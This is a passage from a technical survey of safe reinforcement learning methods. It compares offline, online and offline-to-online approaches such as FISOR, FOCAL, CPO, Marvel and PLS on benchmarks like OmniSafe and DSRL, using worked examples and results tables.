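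The map FISOR learns is less strict than its definition of safety. Keswani and colleagues, who follow FISOR's design, set h to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones. In the hidden pedestrian example, without discounting, a critic trained on squared errors learns the average result of driving fast, which is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 25 = −0.74. Because this is below zero, the method classifies fast driving as safe. The hazard value becomes positive only when the chance of a collision exceeds about 3.8%. When the pedestrian is visible, fast driving has a hazard value of 25, and FISOR correctly excludes it.

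The map can also label safe states as infeasible. To avoid guessing about unfamiliar actions, FISOR estimates the minimum hazard value from recorded actions only. It uses an asymmetric squared error. At the paper's setting of 0.9, errors in one direction count nine times as much as errors in the other. If half of the recorded drivers slowed down for a visible pedestrian and half did not, the hazard values are −1 and 25. The true minimum is −1, but the estimate is 1.6, so the method labels the state infeasible. The car still imitates the drivers who slowed down, because they have the lower hazard value. But the wrong label can spread to earlier states and stop the policy from seeking reward there.

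A hazard value also does not reflect how long a violation lasts. If h is 25 throughout a hazard zone, every action inside the zone has a hazard value of 25, so the critic cannot show which actions lead out. An average cost limit counts every unsafe step, so it favours leaving quickly. State-wise limits are therefore better at preventing avoidable violations, while cost totals are more informative once a violation has begun.

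FISOR does not need a cost limit, so the designer does not have to choose one, but the policy also cannot make use of a permitted budget. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless tested it against average-cost limits of 10 and 5 per episode, and it met them on all 26 tasks. It still committed violations, with an average cost of about 9 on a task where a car pushes a box.

### Following the critics' gradients

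FISOR's exponential weights can magnify errors in the critics. If α₁ is 1 and the critic overestimates an action's advantage by 2, the action's weight is 7.4 times too large, and a few such errors can dominate training. Practical versions cap the weights, but then all actions that reach the cap get the same weight. FOCAL, a 2026 method by Keswani and colleagues, keeps FISOR's map of safe states and replaces the weights with gradients.

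FOCAL's policy is a variational autoencoder like the one in LSPC. For a recorded action a and the network's reconstruction â, the loss is

‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s, â) if the state and the recorded action are both safe,

‖a − â‖² + λ_h Q_h(s, â) if both are unsafe,

plus the usual penalty that keeps the codes near a standard normal distribution. FOCAL skips steps where the two labels disagree. Here λ_r and λ_h are step sizes, not Lagrange multipliers, and each recorded step follows the gradient of only one critic, so reward and safety never compete within a step.

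The squared error acts as the behaviour regularization. The best reconstruction differs from the recorded action by λ_r/2 times the slope of the reward critic, which is 0.3 when λ_r = 0.2 and the slope is 3. FISOR's training only reweights recorded actions, whereas FOCAL's can improve on them slightly. FOCAL's training could also make a safe action unsafe, because the first loss does not contain the hazard critic. Keswani and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting hazard value, but the bound is above zero.

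The second part of the method, latent feasibility guidance, applies when the robot acts. FOCAL draws random codes with a standard deviation of −V_h(s), kept between a small minimum and 1. Far from danger, where V_h is −1, it samples from the full range of learned behaviour. Near or beyond the boundary, the standard deviation falls to the minimum, so the robot sticks to the most typical actions for that state. LSPC instead restricts its codes equally in every state. FOCAL then discards candidates with a positive hazard value and picks the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If none remains, it picks the candidate with the lowest hazard value.

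On two tasks, a version with capped exponential weights exceeded the cost limit at several points during training, while FOCAL stayed below it. The adjustable range of codes met the limit on all four tasks where the researchers compared it with fixed ranges, and it earned at least as much reward as any fixed range that also met it. FOCAL met the limit on every benchmark task they tried, but they note that the benchmark measures average cost, not state-wise safety. FOCAL is also faster than FISOR because it generates each action in one pass through the network. Running a simulated walker for 1,000 steps took 1.4 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 with FISOR.

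## What the comparisons show

Researchers usually test CPO against other online methods, and offline methods against one another. Studies that run CPO and an offline safe method on the same tasks with the same cost limit are hard to find. There is no such test in the two main collections of scores, which are the OmniSafe library's results and DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), the 38-task benchmark for offline methods.

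*Guided Online Distillation*, which Su and colleagues cite, trains online with help from offline demonstrations, so its final policy depends on both kinds of experience. In driving, a direct comparison of online and offline methods would have to be run in a simulator, since Liu and colleagues point out that an agent cannot explore unknown actions on real roads.

### Two tables from one library

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) includes CPO and four offline methods, but its developers tested CPO on different tasks from the offline methods, so the results don't allow a direct comparison. The offline methods are BCQ-Lag; COptiDICE; VAE-BC, which imitates the data using a variational autoencoder; and C-CRR, which uses critics to decide which recorded actions to imitate.

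OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives CPO's results on 14 tasks after 10 million steps, with a cost limit of 25. CPO's average cost was under the limit on all six speed-limit tasks, ranging from 0.2 for the humanoid to 21.9 for the two-legged walker. It was over the limit on all eight navigation tasks, at 28.8 to 48.9.

OmniSafe's *Offline Algorithms* uses the same limit but only two tasks, versions of Circle for a point-shaped robot and a car. Each task has three datasets, and a higher β setting means more of the recorded trajectories are safe. The table shows the average cost per episode.

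| Robot and dataset | VAE-BC | C-CRR | BCQ-Lag | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, β = 0.25 | 110 | 127 | 113 | 67 |
| Point, β = 0.50 | 62 | 97 | 95 | 54 |
| Point, β = 0.75 | 41 | 50 | 85 | 70 |
| Car, β = 0.25 | 151 | 123 | 125 | 91 |
| Car, β = 0.50 | 126 | 89 | 108 | 71 |
| Car, β = 0.75 | 86 | 48 | 78 | 49 |

Every offline result exceeds the cost limit, most by far more than CPO's results on the navigation tasks. This does not show that CPO is safer, because the table for CPO includes no Circle tasks. The 2017 experiments did test CPO on Circle, but with different robots, cost limits and episode lengths.

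The offline results also depend heavily on the data. For the point robot, plain imitation's cost fell from 110 to 41 as the share of safe trajectories rose, while COptiDICE's stayed between 54 and 70. Of the four methods, COptiDICE was the safest with the worst dataset, and imitation was the safest with the best one. A comparison between CPO and "offline learning" could therefore favor either one, depending on the dataset.

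### Why the offline tables leave CPO out

CPO needs fresh data after every update, so the usual offline rules exclude it. Researchers could still run it in the simulator and report its results as a reference, since the offline benchmarks already use simulators to test the finished policies.

Wachi and colleagues compared their method only with offline ones because, they write, standard online approaches "often violate safety constraints during training" and pursue a different objective. They want a single policy that can serve many cost limits and stays safe during both learning and operation. CPO trains a policy for one limit and sometimes violates that limit during training.

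Their first reason is a good argument against using CPO on a real robot that could hurt someone, but a weaker one for leaving it out of a simulated test, where violations harm nobody and researchers can count them. Zheng and colleagues similarly note that CPO has a theoretical guarantee but that online methods cannot ensure safety throughout training. Reporting violations during training alongside the final cost would show how much this matters on each task.

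Researchers who study online methods leave out offline methods just as consistently. Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 existing algorithms, including CPO, all of which learn online. They ran the experiments in OmniSafe, which also included offline algorithms.

### How DSRL collected its data

Liu and colleagues released DSRL in 2023 because the existing offline datasets had no safety constraints. It contains about 75,000 trajectories from three simulators. Safety Gymnasium supplies 21 of the 38 tasks, and BulletSafetyGym supplies eight similar ones with shorter episodes. The other nine come from MetaDrive, a self-driving simulator with varied roads and traffic.

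Liu and colleagues collected the trajectories from online agents, which they trained with the seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms in their own library, FSRL: CPO, FOCOPS, CVPO and four Lagrangian methods. They gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training and recorded what the agents did. They also kept a minimum amount of randomness in the policies so that the agents would keep exploring when the limit changed.

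The researchers then merged the recordings and removed trajectories whose reward and cost were very similar to those of many others. For example, if 1,000 trajectories have a reward of about 50 and a cost of about 20, the filter might keep only a few of them. The resulting datasets cover behaviour from cautious to reckless more evenly than the original recordings did.

Offline methods tested on DSRL therefore learn partly from policies trained with CPO and similar algorithms. The datasets record observations, actions, rewards and costs, but not which algorithm chose each action, so a user cannot isolate CPO's contribution. When an offline method finds a safe, high-reward policy, its success may depend partly on an online agent having found similar behaviour first. The offline method's score does not count the violations the online agents committed during training.

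### How DSRL scores a policy

Liu and colleagues trained each method with three cost limits per task: 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each policy for 20 episodes, so each published score is an average over 180 episodes.

The normalized reward is

(R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min),

where R is the policy's average return, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. If the recorded returns range from 10 to 50, a policy with a return of 40 scores 0.75. The highest return may come from a trajectory that broke the limit, so even the best safe policy may score well below 1. DSRL counts a method as safe on a task if its normalized cost is below 1 on average.

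Averaging over three limits can hide violations. Suppose a method produces a policy with a cost of 34 whatever the limit. With limits of 20, 40 and 80, its normalized costs are 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43. The average is 0.99, so the method would count as safe under DSRL's rule although it exceeds the strictest limit by 70%. A method that exceeded every limit by 5% would count as unsafe. CPO would tend to fail under this rule because its cost often ends up slightly above the limit.

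### The 2023 scores

The first DSRL results are now mainly of historical interest, but later papers still use many of the same methods as baselines. The table gives the average normalized reward, then the average normalized cost. BC-All imitates the whole dataset, and BC-Safe imitates only the trajectories that stay within the cost limit.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
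|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |

BC-Safe, which only copies safe examples, was the only method with an average cost below the limit in all three simulators. CDT earned considerably more reward, with costs close to the limit. The methods that rely on critics or on reweighting the data were much less consistent. CPQ, for instance, had about 12 times the permitted cost on one task where a car has to press buttons, but in MetaDrive it had almost no cost and earned no reward.

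An average cost close to 1 can also hide many failures. In Safety Gymnasium, CDT had an average cost of 1.06 but exceeded the limit on 12 of the 21 tasks. BC-Safe exceeded it on four.

A single extreme result can change how the methods rank. BCQ-Lag had the highest average cost in Safety Gymnasium, largely because its cost on HalfCheetah was 18 times the limit. Without that task, its average falls from 3.29 to 2.55, which is lower than CPQ's 2.89 and COptiDICE's 2.78 on the same 20 tasks.

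OmniSafe and DSRL report opposite results on whether COptiDICE or BCQ-Lag, both offline methods, is safer on Circle tasks. COptiDICE had the lower cost on all six of OmniSafe's Circle datasets. BCQ-Lag had the lower cost on all four of DSRL's Circle tasks from Safety Gymnasium, by a wide margin on the easier of the two point-robot tasks (2.38 against 5.51). The datasets, cost limits and code all differ, and any of these could explain the conflict. Since two tests of the same offline methods can give opposite results, a single test of CPO against an offline method would also be weak evidence of which is safer.

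Results also depend on the simulator. Safety Gymnasium and BulletSafetyGym both have a task where a car drives in a circle, and they define it almost identically. CDT's normalized cost rose from 0.95 in BulletSafetyGym to 1.73 on the easier of the two Safety Gymnasium versions, and CPQ's rose from 0.33 to 2.29. Liu and colleagues attribute such gaps to Safety Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps.

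### Changing the data on purpose

Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on altered datasets. Most methods had higher costs with less data. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive to the amount of data, but CDT was not.

In another test, they relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. This imitates records in which dangerous behaviour happened to turn out well. Some methods did much worse with these false examples. In Safety Gymnasium, CPQ's reward fell sharply and its cost rose.

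The researchers also removed the most rewarding half of the low-cost trajectories, which left a "tempting" dataset where high rewards came mainly with high costs. In BulletSafetyGym, policies trained on this data usually had high rewards and high costs. When they instead removed the most rewarding half of the high-cost trajectories, costs tended to fall.

None of these changes would affect CPO, because it collects its own data. This is an advantage when the available records are poor. It also means researchers can make CPO look better or worse by choosing a different dataset for the offline method it is compared with.

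### Scores since 2024

Recent offline methods do much better on DSRL. CORSDICE, QPT and FOCAL all met the limit on every task their developers tried.

Counting the tasks on which a method meets the limit therefore no longer distinguishes between the best methods. Reward still can, but a fair ranking would need the same limits, seeds and rules for choosing settings. Hu and colleagues report that QPT beats earlier methods, and Keswani and colleagues describe FOCAL's returns as competitive or higher, but these claims come from separate experiments and do not establish which method is better.

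Wachi and colleagues (2025) retested several older methods on nine DSRL tasks, with a single cost limit of 20 and five runs per task. They also tested CCAC, a newer method that learns how the cost limit should affect the choice of actions. For each method, the table gives the number of tasks on which its average cost was within the limit and its normalized reward averaged over all nine tasks.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward |
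|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 8 | 0.00 |
| CDT | 7 | 0.72 |
| CCAC | 4 | 0.56 |
| COptiDICE | 4 | 0.45 |
| BEAR-Lag | 3 | 0.38 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1 | 0.78 |

PLS, the paper's own method, which also uses some new experience, met the limit on all nine tasks.

CPQ ranks first on safety, but most of its policies were useless. With the four-legged ant, its normalized reward was −1.01, far below that of the worst trajectory in the dataset. BCQ-Lag has the highest average reward and the worst safety record. CDT is the most useful method in the table, although it ranks first on neither reward nor safety.

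CPQ's scores also changed a lot from the first benchmark. On a task where a drone must fly forward, CPQ's normalized cost was 3.52 in 2023 and 0.00 in the newer test, even though Wachi and colleagues used the benchmark's code library. The 2023 figure is an average over limits of 10, 20 and 40, and CPQ trains a separate policy for each limit, so its results at 20 may have been unusual.

Lower limits are a harder test, and CAPS met them much less often. Chemingui and colleagues tested O3SRL with a limit of 5, half the lowest limit in the original benchmark. O3SRL stayed within this limit on the drone task described earlier, but earned about a quarter less reward than at a limit of 40.

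### Comparing CPO with DSRL scores

OmniSafe's CPO results and the 2023 DSRL results have 13 tasks in common. The table puts their average normalized costs side by side.

| Tasks | CPO | BC-Safe | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight navigation tasks | 1.61 | 0.65 | 1.42 |
| Five speed-limit tasks | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

CPO and CDT both exceeded the limit on every navigation task and met it on every speed-limit task. This suggests that the navigation tasks are harder to do safely, whether an agent learns online or offline.

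The table cannot show which method is better. CPO had a cost limit of 25, while the other two columns average over limits of 20, 40 and 80. The rewards aren't comparable either, because OmniSafe reports raw returns and DSRL reports normalized ones. BC-Safe's low costs may come from a conservative policy that also earned much less reward.

It would also be unfair to compare the 2017 version of CPO with the best offline methods of 2026, because the age of a method may explain as much of the difference as whether it learns online or offline. The newest offline methods stay within the limit on these navigation tasks, but so does CSPO, a recent online method, on the four navigation tasks where Belouadah and colleagues tested it.

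### What a fair comparison would need

OmniSafe's training step counts for offline methods and CPO can't be fairly compared. It tests offline methods after 1 million steps, each of which updates the networks using stored data, and CPO after 10 million steps, each of which is an action in the simulator.

Producing a dataset can also take many more environment steps than the dataset contains. OmniSafe's example script for collecting data takes 500,000 steps from each of two trained agents, one using PPO, which ignores costs, and the other using its Lagrangian version. Each agent has already been through 500 rounds of online training. At OmniSafe's usual 20,000 steps per round, the two agents together trained for 20 million steps before generating a dataset of 1 million.

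Whether to count the experience in an offline dataset depends on where the data come from. If a hospital already has records of past treatments, only the new experience should count. If engineers have to run a robot to create the dataset, the robot's collisions should count against offline learning.

For CPO, the comparison should report constraint violations throughout training as well as the final cost. It could count the violations that occur before a method reaches a given reward, as Liu and colleagues did for CVPO. An offline method that reached that reward would commit no violations during training, though its dataset might contain many.

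OmniSafe's *Case Study* looks at the largest violations and the spread of episode costs during training for CPO and three other online methods, which reveals dangerous episodes that an average can hide. However, its plots leave out results more than three standard deviations from the average, which could exclude the episodes that matter most for safety.

Tuning can give offline methods uncounted online experience. If researchers try ten settings on one task and test each as DSRL does, with 180 episodes, they run 1,800 episodes. At an average of 60 unsafe steps per episode, that adds up to 108,000 unsafe steps in a supposedly offline experiment. This is harmless in a simulator, but a hospital could not choose a treatment policy this way. CPO needs tuning too, and every setting would require another full training run. One solution is to fix the settings in advance, as Liu and colleagues did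 for CDT, using the same settings on every DSRL task.

A comparison should also give both methods the same cost limit and report results separately for each limit. If the requirement is an average cost below 25, CPO with a limit of 25 will fail about half the time. An engineer would set a lower limit, perhaps 20, and check whether the final cost stays under 25.

An informative experiment would train CPO once, save everything it does, and then train an offline method on that record. Both methods would have used the same experience, with the same constraint violations. If the offline policy performed better, it would show that CPO had discarded useful data. Researchers could repeat the test with data from human drivers or a simple hand-written controller to find out whether offline learning depends on CPO exploring first.

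### How the ranking can reverse

Even with all of this fixed, the winner can depend on whether unsafe steps during training count. Suppose CPO trains for 10,000 episodes, averaging 35 unsafe steps in each, and ends with a policy that averages 25. An offline method learns from existing records and produces a policy that earns the same reward but averages 40. CPO's final policy is safer, but its training added 350,000 unsafe steps, while the offline method's added none.

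| Measure | CPO | Offline method | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode of the final policy | 25 | 40 | CPO |
| Unsafe steps during training | 350,000 | 0 | Offline |
| Total after 10,000 episodes in use | 600,000 | 400,000 | Offline |
| Total after 50,000 episodes in use | 1,600,000 | 2,000,000 | CPO |

The totals are equal after about 23,300 episodes in use. On this measure alone, CPO's harmful training could therefore be justifiable for a robot that will work for years, but not for one that will do a short job. With a limit of 30, however, the offline policy would be unacceptable no matter how briefly the robot used it.

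Small changes to the example affect when, or whether, CPO comes out ahead. If engineers had to collect the offline data themselves, taking 100,000 unsafe steps to do so, CPO would catch up after about 16,700 episodes. If CPO could train entirely in an accurate simulator, it would be ahead from the first episode. But if the offline policy also had a cost of 25, CPO would never make up for the 350,000 unsafe steps in its training.

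## Starting offline and continuing online

Offline-to-online learning is meant to combine the harmless training of offline methods with CPO's ability to measure the costs of its own policy. The agent first learns a cautious policy from recorded data and then improves it by acting. The simplest version keeps the offline policy and critics and continues training with an ordinary online algorithm, but this often works badly when there is a cost limit.

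### Why a cautious policy stays cautious

*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* introduces the Marvel method, but first shows how simple online fine-tuning of an offline policy fails. The researchers trained a policy offline with CPQ, which raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions. They then fine-tuned it with SAC-Lagrangian, an online method that learns reward and cost critics and balances them with a stored multiplier. In BallCircle, with a cost limit of 20, the offline policy had a reward of 166 and a cost of 11. After 100 updates of fine-tuning, its reward had fallen to 55 and its cost to zero. An agent trained online from scratch had a reward of 171 by then, but its cost was 89.

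The offline critics cause part of the trouble. Most recorded steps have no cost, so the cost critic predicts very low costs for familiar actions, while CPQ's penalty raises the predicted costs of unfamiliar ones. For example, a familiar action might have a predicted reward of 10 and a predicted cost of 2, while an unfamiliar action has a reward of 20 and a true cost of 8, which CPQ has raised to 37.5. With a multiplier of 0.65 on cost, the familiar action scores 8.7 and the unfamiliar one scores −4.4 instead of the correct 14.8. The agent therefore avoids the better action and doesn't collect the data that would correct the estimate.

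CPQ's reward critic is unreliable too, because it ignores the future reward of any action that the cost critic rejects. The researchers compared the critics' rankings with measured returns, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. The reward critic scored −0.39 on recorded states and actions in BallCircle, so it tended to give higher rankings to those with lower returns.

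### Re-evaluating the offline policy

Marvel's first step, value pre-alignment, retrains both critics on the same dataset before the agent acts. It leaves the offline policy π₀ unchanged and moves the reward critic toward

r + γE[Q(s′, a′) − α log π₀(a′|s′)], with a′ from π₀.

Without the α term, this is fitted Q-evaluation, which Le and colleagues used to estimate costs. Fitted Q-evaluation has no penalty for unfamiliar actions. The α term adjusts the values according to the offline policy's uncertainty over actions. The cost critic has a target of the same form, with a smaller α.

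The table shows the rank correlations before and after this step, for states and actions from the dataset and for random ones.

| Critic and starting points | BallCircle, before | BallCircle, after | CarRun, before | CarRun, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, from the dataset | −0.39 | 0.83 | −0.51 | 0.83 |
| Reward, random | −0.24 | 0.57 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Cost, from the dataset | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.43 | 0.49 |
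| Cost, random | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.13 |

The critics improved most where there was data. In CarRun, a task where a car has to drive forward without going too fast, the reward critic's rankings for random starting points were still no better than chance.

The paper's theorem has a similar weakness. After K rounds, the typical error of a critic is at most

√(Cε)/(1 − γ) + γᴷ × (the original error),

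where ε is the error of each round of training. With γ = 0.99, 500 rounds reduce the second term to less than 1% of the original error. But C is the largest ratio between how often π₀ takes an action in some state and how often the dataset contains it, so it is infinite if π₀ ever does something that the data lack. The bound also averages the error over the offline policy's own behaviour, so it reveals little about the new actions that online learning needs to try.

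In practice, the realigned critics were too optimistic about unfamiliar actions, which the researchers consider helpful because it encourages the agent to explore. Luo and colleagues are more careful when they re-evaluate offline policies for tasks without a cost limit. They use the values of the offline policy's own actions as anchors and lower any estimate that exceeds them.

Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the reward critic was the bigger obstacle in BallCircle. Realigning only the cost critic gave a final reward of 64, and realigning only the reward critic gave 365. Realigning both gave 511, and adding the α term raised this to 604. All four versions met the cost limit.

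### Finding a new multiplier

SAC-Lagrangian also needs a starting value for its multiplier, and offline training does not provide a usable one. CPQ has no multiplier, and BEAR-Lagrangian's multiplier in BallCircle was 1,500, far above the 0.65 that SAC-Lagrangian needed.

The ordinary update would close this gap very slowly. At the paper's learning rate of 0.0001, a policy with zero cost and a limit of 20 lowers the multiplier by only 0.002 per update, so bringing it down from 1,500 would take about 750,000 updates. Starting from zero is better but still slow. If the cost exceeds the limit by 70, the multiplier rises by 0.007 per update and needs more than 90 updates to reach 0.65. The agent breaks the limit throughout that time, and the optimistic critics make such violations more likely.

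The realigned agent controlled its cost well when the multiplier started at 0.65, a value the researchers found by trial and error. Starting at zero caused substantial violations. A good starting value was not enough by itself, because the agent still learned poorly without realigned critics.

Marvel avoids the search for a starting value by changing the multiplier faster. It uses a PID controller like the one from Stooke and colleagues, but adjusts the controller's strength during training. After each update, it multiplies the gains for the current and accumulated excess cost by

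1 + 0.05(c̄ − d)/c̄,

where c̄ is the recent average cost and d is the limit. With an average of 40 and a limit of 20, the gains grow by 2.5% per update and double after about 28 updates. With an average of 10, they shrink by 5% per update, which prevents overreaction when the policy is already safe. The gain that responds to rising costs grows when costs fluctuate. With fixed gains, the average cost stayed close to the limit, but individual policies often exceeded it by a wide margin.

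### How well Marvel works

The Marvel experiments used ten simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 20 and five runs per task. The table gives reward, then cost, for the six main tasks after a fifth of the fine-tuning (100 updates for the first four tasks and 800 for the last two). "Simple fine-tuning" continues from the offline policy and critics without Marvel's changes.

| Task | Offline policy | Marvel | Simple fine-tuning | From scratch |
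|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11.0 | 580 / 19.2 | 55 / 0.0 | 171 / 88.9 |
| BallRun | 262 / 3.0 | 276 / 5.8 | 346 / 22.1 | 1,056 / 75.4 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14.0 | 331 / 18.8 | 73 / 71.1 | 49 / 16.4 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72.0 | 538 / 17.0 | 384 / 64.4 | 337 / 74.3 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17.0 | 1,344 / 19.2 | 1,696 / 180.5 | 39 / 0.0 |

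Marvel met the limit on all six tasks, at this point and at the end. Its main advantage is speed. In BallCircle, each update used three episodes of 200 steps, so Marvel reached a reward of 580 after about 60,000 steps. According to the Marvel paper, a standard implementation of SAC-Lagrangian performs better when trained for 1.5 million steps.

Part of the gain reflects a weak starting point. The benchmark datasets include random behaviour, added to control their quality, and CPQ often learns overcautious policies. In the same paper, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) reached a reward of 522 in BallCircle with offline training alone, 86% of Marvel's final reward, at a cost of 18. But CDT exceeded the cost limit on four of the six tasks both before and after fine-tuning. Marvel's result on AntCircle is also less impressive than it looks, because its final reward was 5.6, whereas CDT's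 offline policy reached 222, although at a cost of 55.

Marvel does not keep every policy safe during fine-tuning. Costs sometimes spiked at the start, before the controller had raised the multiplier. With BEAR-Lagrangian in place of CPQ, Marvel's cost in CarRun was 60 after 100 updates and only later fell to 19. On AntRun, another of the ten tasks, fine-tuning barely improved either reward or cost.

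### Whether CPO could take over

Marvel was not tested with CPO, so its results provide little evidence about CPO. The paper groups CPO with methods that must keep a multiplier matched to the policy, but CPO calculates its multiplier from each new batch, so it would have no old multiplier to correct. CPO could also keep only the offline policy and fit new critics to its first batch, though nobody seems to have tested this. None of the other fine-tuning methods in this section uses CPO's update either.

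The small amount of data would be an obstacle. A CPO update in recent benchmarks uses 20,000 steps, so the 60,000 steps that Marvel used in BallCircle would allow only three updates. CPO's usual trust region would keep the policy close to where it started over those three updates. Smaller batches would allow more updates but give worse estimates. With three episodes per batch and a standard deviation of 20 in episode cost, the standard error of the mean cost would be about 12, more than half the cost limit. In CarRun, where the offline policy had a cost of 72, CPO would also have to begin with recovery steps.

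*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) compares CPO with a policy first trained offline. The method learns a world model, a network that predicts future camera images, rewards and costs, and uses it to train a policy on recorded data. During online fine-tuning, FOSP freezes this policy and trains a new one beside it. Both policies propose an action at each step, and FOSP chooses between them at random, giving a higher probability to the action with the better balance of predicted reward and cost.

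On five Safety Gymnasium tasks, FOSP's offline policies had an average reward of about 11 and an average cost of about 8. After 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, the average reward had risen to about 16 and the average cost had fallen to about 0.5. CPO, trained from scratch for 10 million steps, had an average reward of 14.5 and an average cost of 52.

The difference is large, but the methods had different aims. FOSP is designed to avoid all violations, while Cao and colleagues ran CPO under the protocol of Ray and colleagues, which permits some cost. CPO's cost of 45 on PointGoal was also well above the 27 or 28 in recent benchmarks. FOSP's training data came partly from two online agents that had each trained for 1.5 million steps on every task.

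Cao and colleagues also tested FOSP on a real robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. They trained it on 200 recorded movements, then changed the shapes or number of the objects and fine-tuned it. Before fine-tuning, the arm reached the target in 20% to 40% of trials and hit an obstacle in 50% to 60%. During fine-tuning, it still hit obstacles in at least 40% of trials. Afterwards, it reached the target in 50% to 65% and hit an obstacle in 20% to 30%.

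### Fine-tuning for a stricter limit

A policy may also need new experience because the cost limit is now lower than the cost of any trajectory in the data. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer that, like CDT, receives the remaining cost budget as an input. For a task in which HalfCheetah had to run with limited total torque, the researchers removed every trajectory with a cost below 3,928 from the data. Given a limit of 3,700, the offline policy averaged a cost of 4,046.

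To fine-tune the policy, SaFormer sets progressively lower target costs, runs the policy, and labels each new trajectory with its actual cost. It then adds these trajectories to the dataset and continues training. After 200 new trajectories, the average cost was 3,656, and the policy also met the eight looser limits in the test. Zhang and colleagues report only costs for this experiment, so the effect on reward is unknown.

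### Adjusting only two numbers

Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), by Wachi and colleagues, changes much less after deployment. It trains a CDT offline, then adjusts only the model's two inputs, the target reward and the target cost, without updating the network again. This can help because the actual returns often differ from the targets. A policy given a cost target of 20 may average a cost of 45 on one task and 2 on another.

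PLS learns how the actual returns depend on the targets by running the policy for 20 episodes with each pair of targets it tries. It fits one Gaussian process to the measured rewards and another to the measured costs. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value for each untried pair, with a standard deviation that is small near pairs already tried and larger farther away. PLS considers a pair safe only if

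predicted cost + β × standard deviation ≤ d.

The multiplier β grows with the number of possible pairs and the number of trials. With 1,000 possible pairs, ten trials and a permitted failure probability of 5%, β is about 5.5. If the limit is 20, PLS accepts a pair with a predicted cost of 15 and a standard deviation of 0.5, because the upper estimate is about 17.7. It rejects a pair with the same predicted cost and a standard deviation of 1, because the upper estimate is then 20.5.

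PLS starts from cautious targets and first tries the safe pairs it is least certain about, because these can reveal more safe pairs. It then looks for the highest reward among the pairs it considers safe.

### What PLS guarantees

The main theorem states that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, every policy PLS runs has an expected cost within the limit. This guarantee can fail with the remaining 5% probability, and it depends on the Gaussian processes being accurate. The worst-case bound that Achiam and colleagues proved for CPO holds with certainty if the estimates are exact, but it allows the cost to exceed the limit by a very large amount.

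PLS can offer stronger guarantees than CPO partly because it chooses among far fewer policies. It can only select from what the transformer learned offline, whereas CPO can change thousands of parameters and learn behaviour it has never tried. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that finding near-optimal targets does not guarantee a near-optimal policy.

The theory assumes that the environment is nearly deterministic, that the data include returns like those requested, and that the transformer can imitate the data closely. Under these conditions, the gap between target and actual returns behaves approximately like a Gaussian process and shrinks as the dataset grows. The designer must also know at least one safe pair of targets in advance. Wachi and colleagues call this assumption mild because one can choose low targets, but an imperfect transformer might not follow even those.

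The first assumption fails in the earlier two-action example, where CDT treated lucky outcomes as safe ones. PLS would probably still detect the problem, because it measures the average cost over 20 episodes instead of assuming that the cost matches the target.

The proof adds a safety margin based on how quickly the cost can change between neighbouring targets, but Wachi and colleagues set this margin to zero in their experiments. They report that a few unsafe deployments can occur in practice, and that PLS quickly returned to safe targets when this happened.

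PLS met the limit on all nine tasks, both with a limit of 20 and with a limit of 40. CDT with its usual targets met the limit of 40 on eight tasks. The average normalized rewards were close, at 0.74 for PLS and 0.72 for CDT with a limit of 20, and 0.78 and 0.75 with a limit of 40. Both methods used the same trained network, so the differences come entirely from the targets. With a limit of 20, PLS lowered the normalized cost for an ant running in a circle from 2.23 to 0.77, while the reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41. For the hopper, CDT had been too cautious, and PLS raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83.

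The comparison favours PLS because none of the six offline methods could be adjusted after training. Ten trials of 20 episodes would give PLS 200 episodes of new experience. An engineer could use the same episodes to measure CDT's cost and lower its target by hand, or to choose a stricter limit for CPQ. The results therefore show that a small amount of interaction is valuable, but not that Gaussian processes are the best way to use it.

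### Beginning cautiously or learning from violations

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents A-Lag, which keeps the trained network fixed after deployment and adjusts only a multiplier that makes the policy more cautious as it rises. The multiplier starts at zero, rises after an episode that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. A-Lag doesn't need an offline multiplier, so it avoids the mismatch that Marvel has to correct. But it starts at its least cautious setting and may have to exceed the budget before it becomes more cautious, whereas PLS starts with targets that should be safe.

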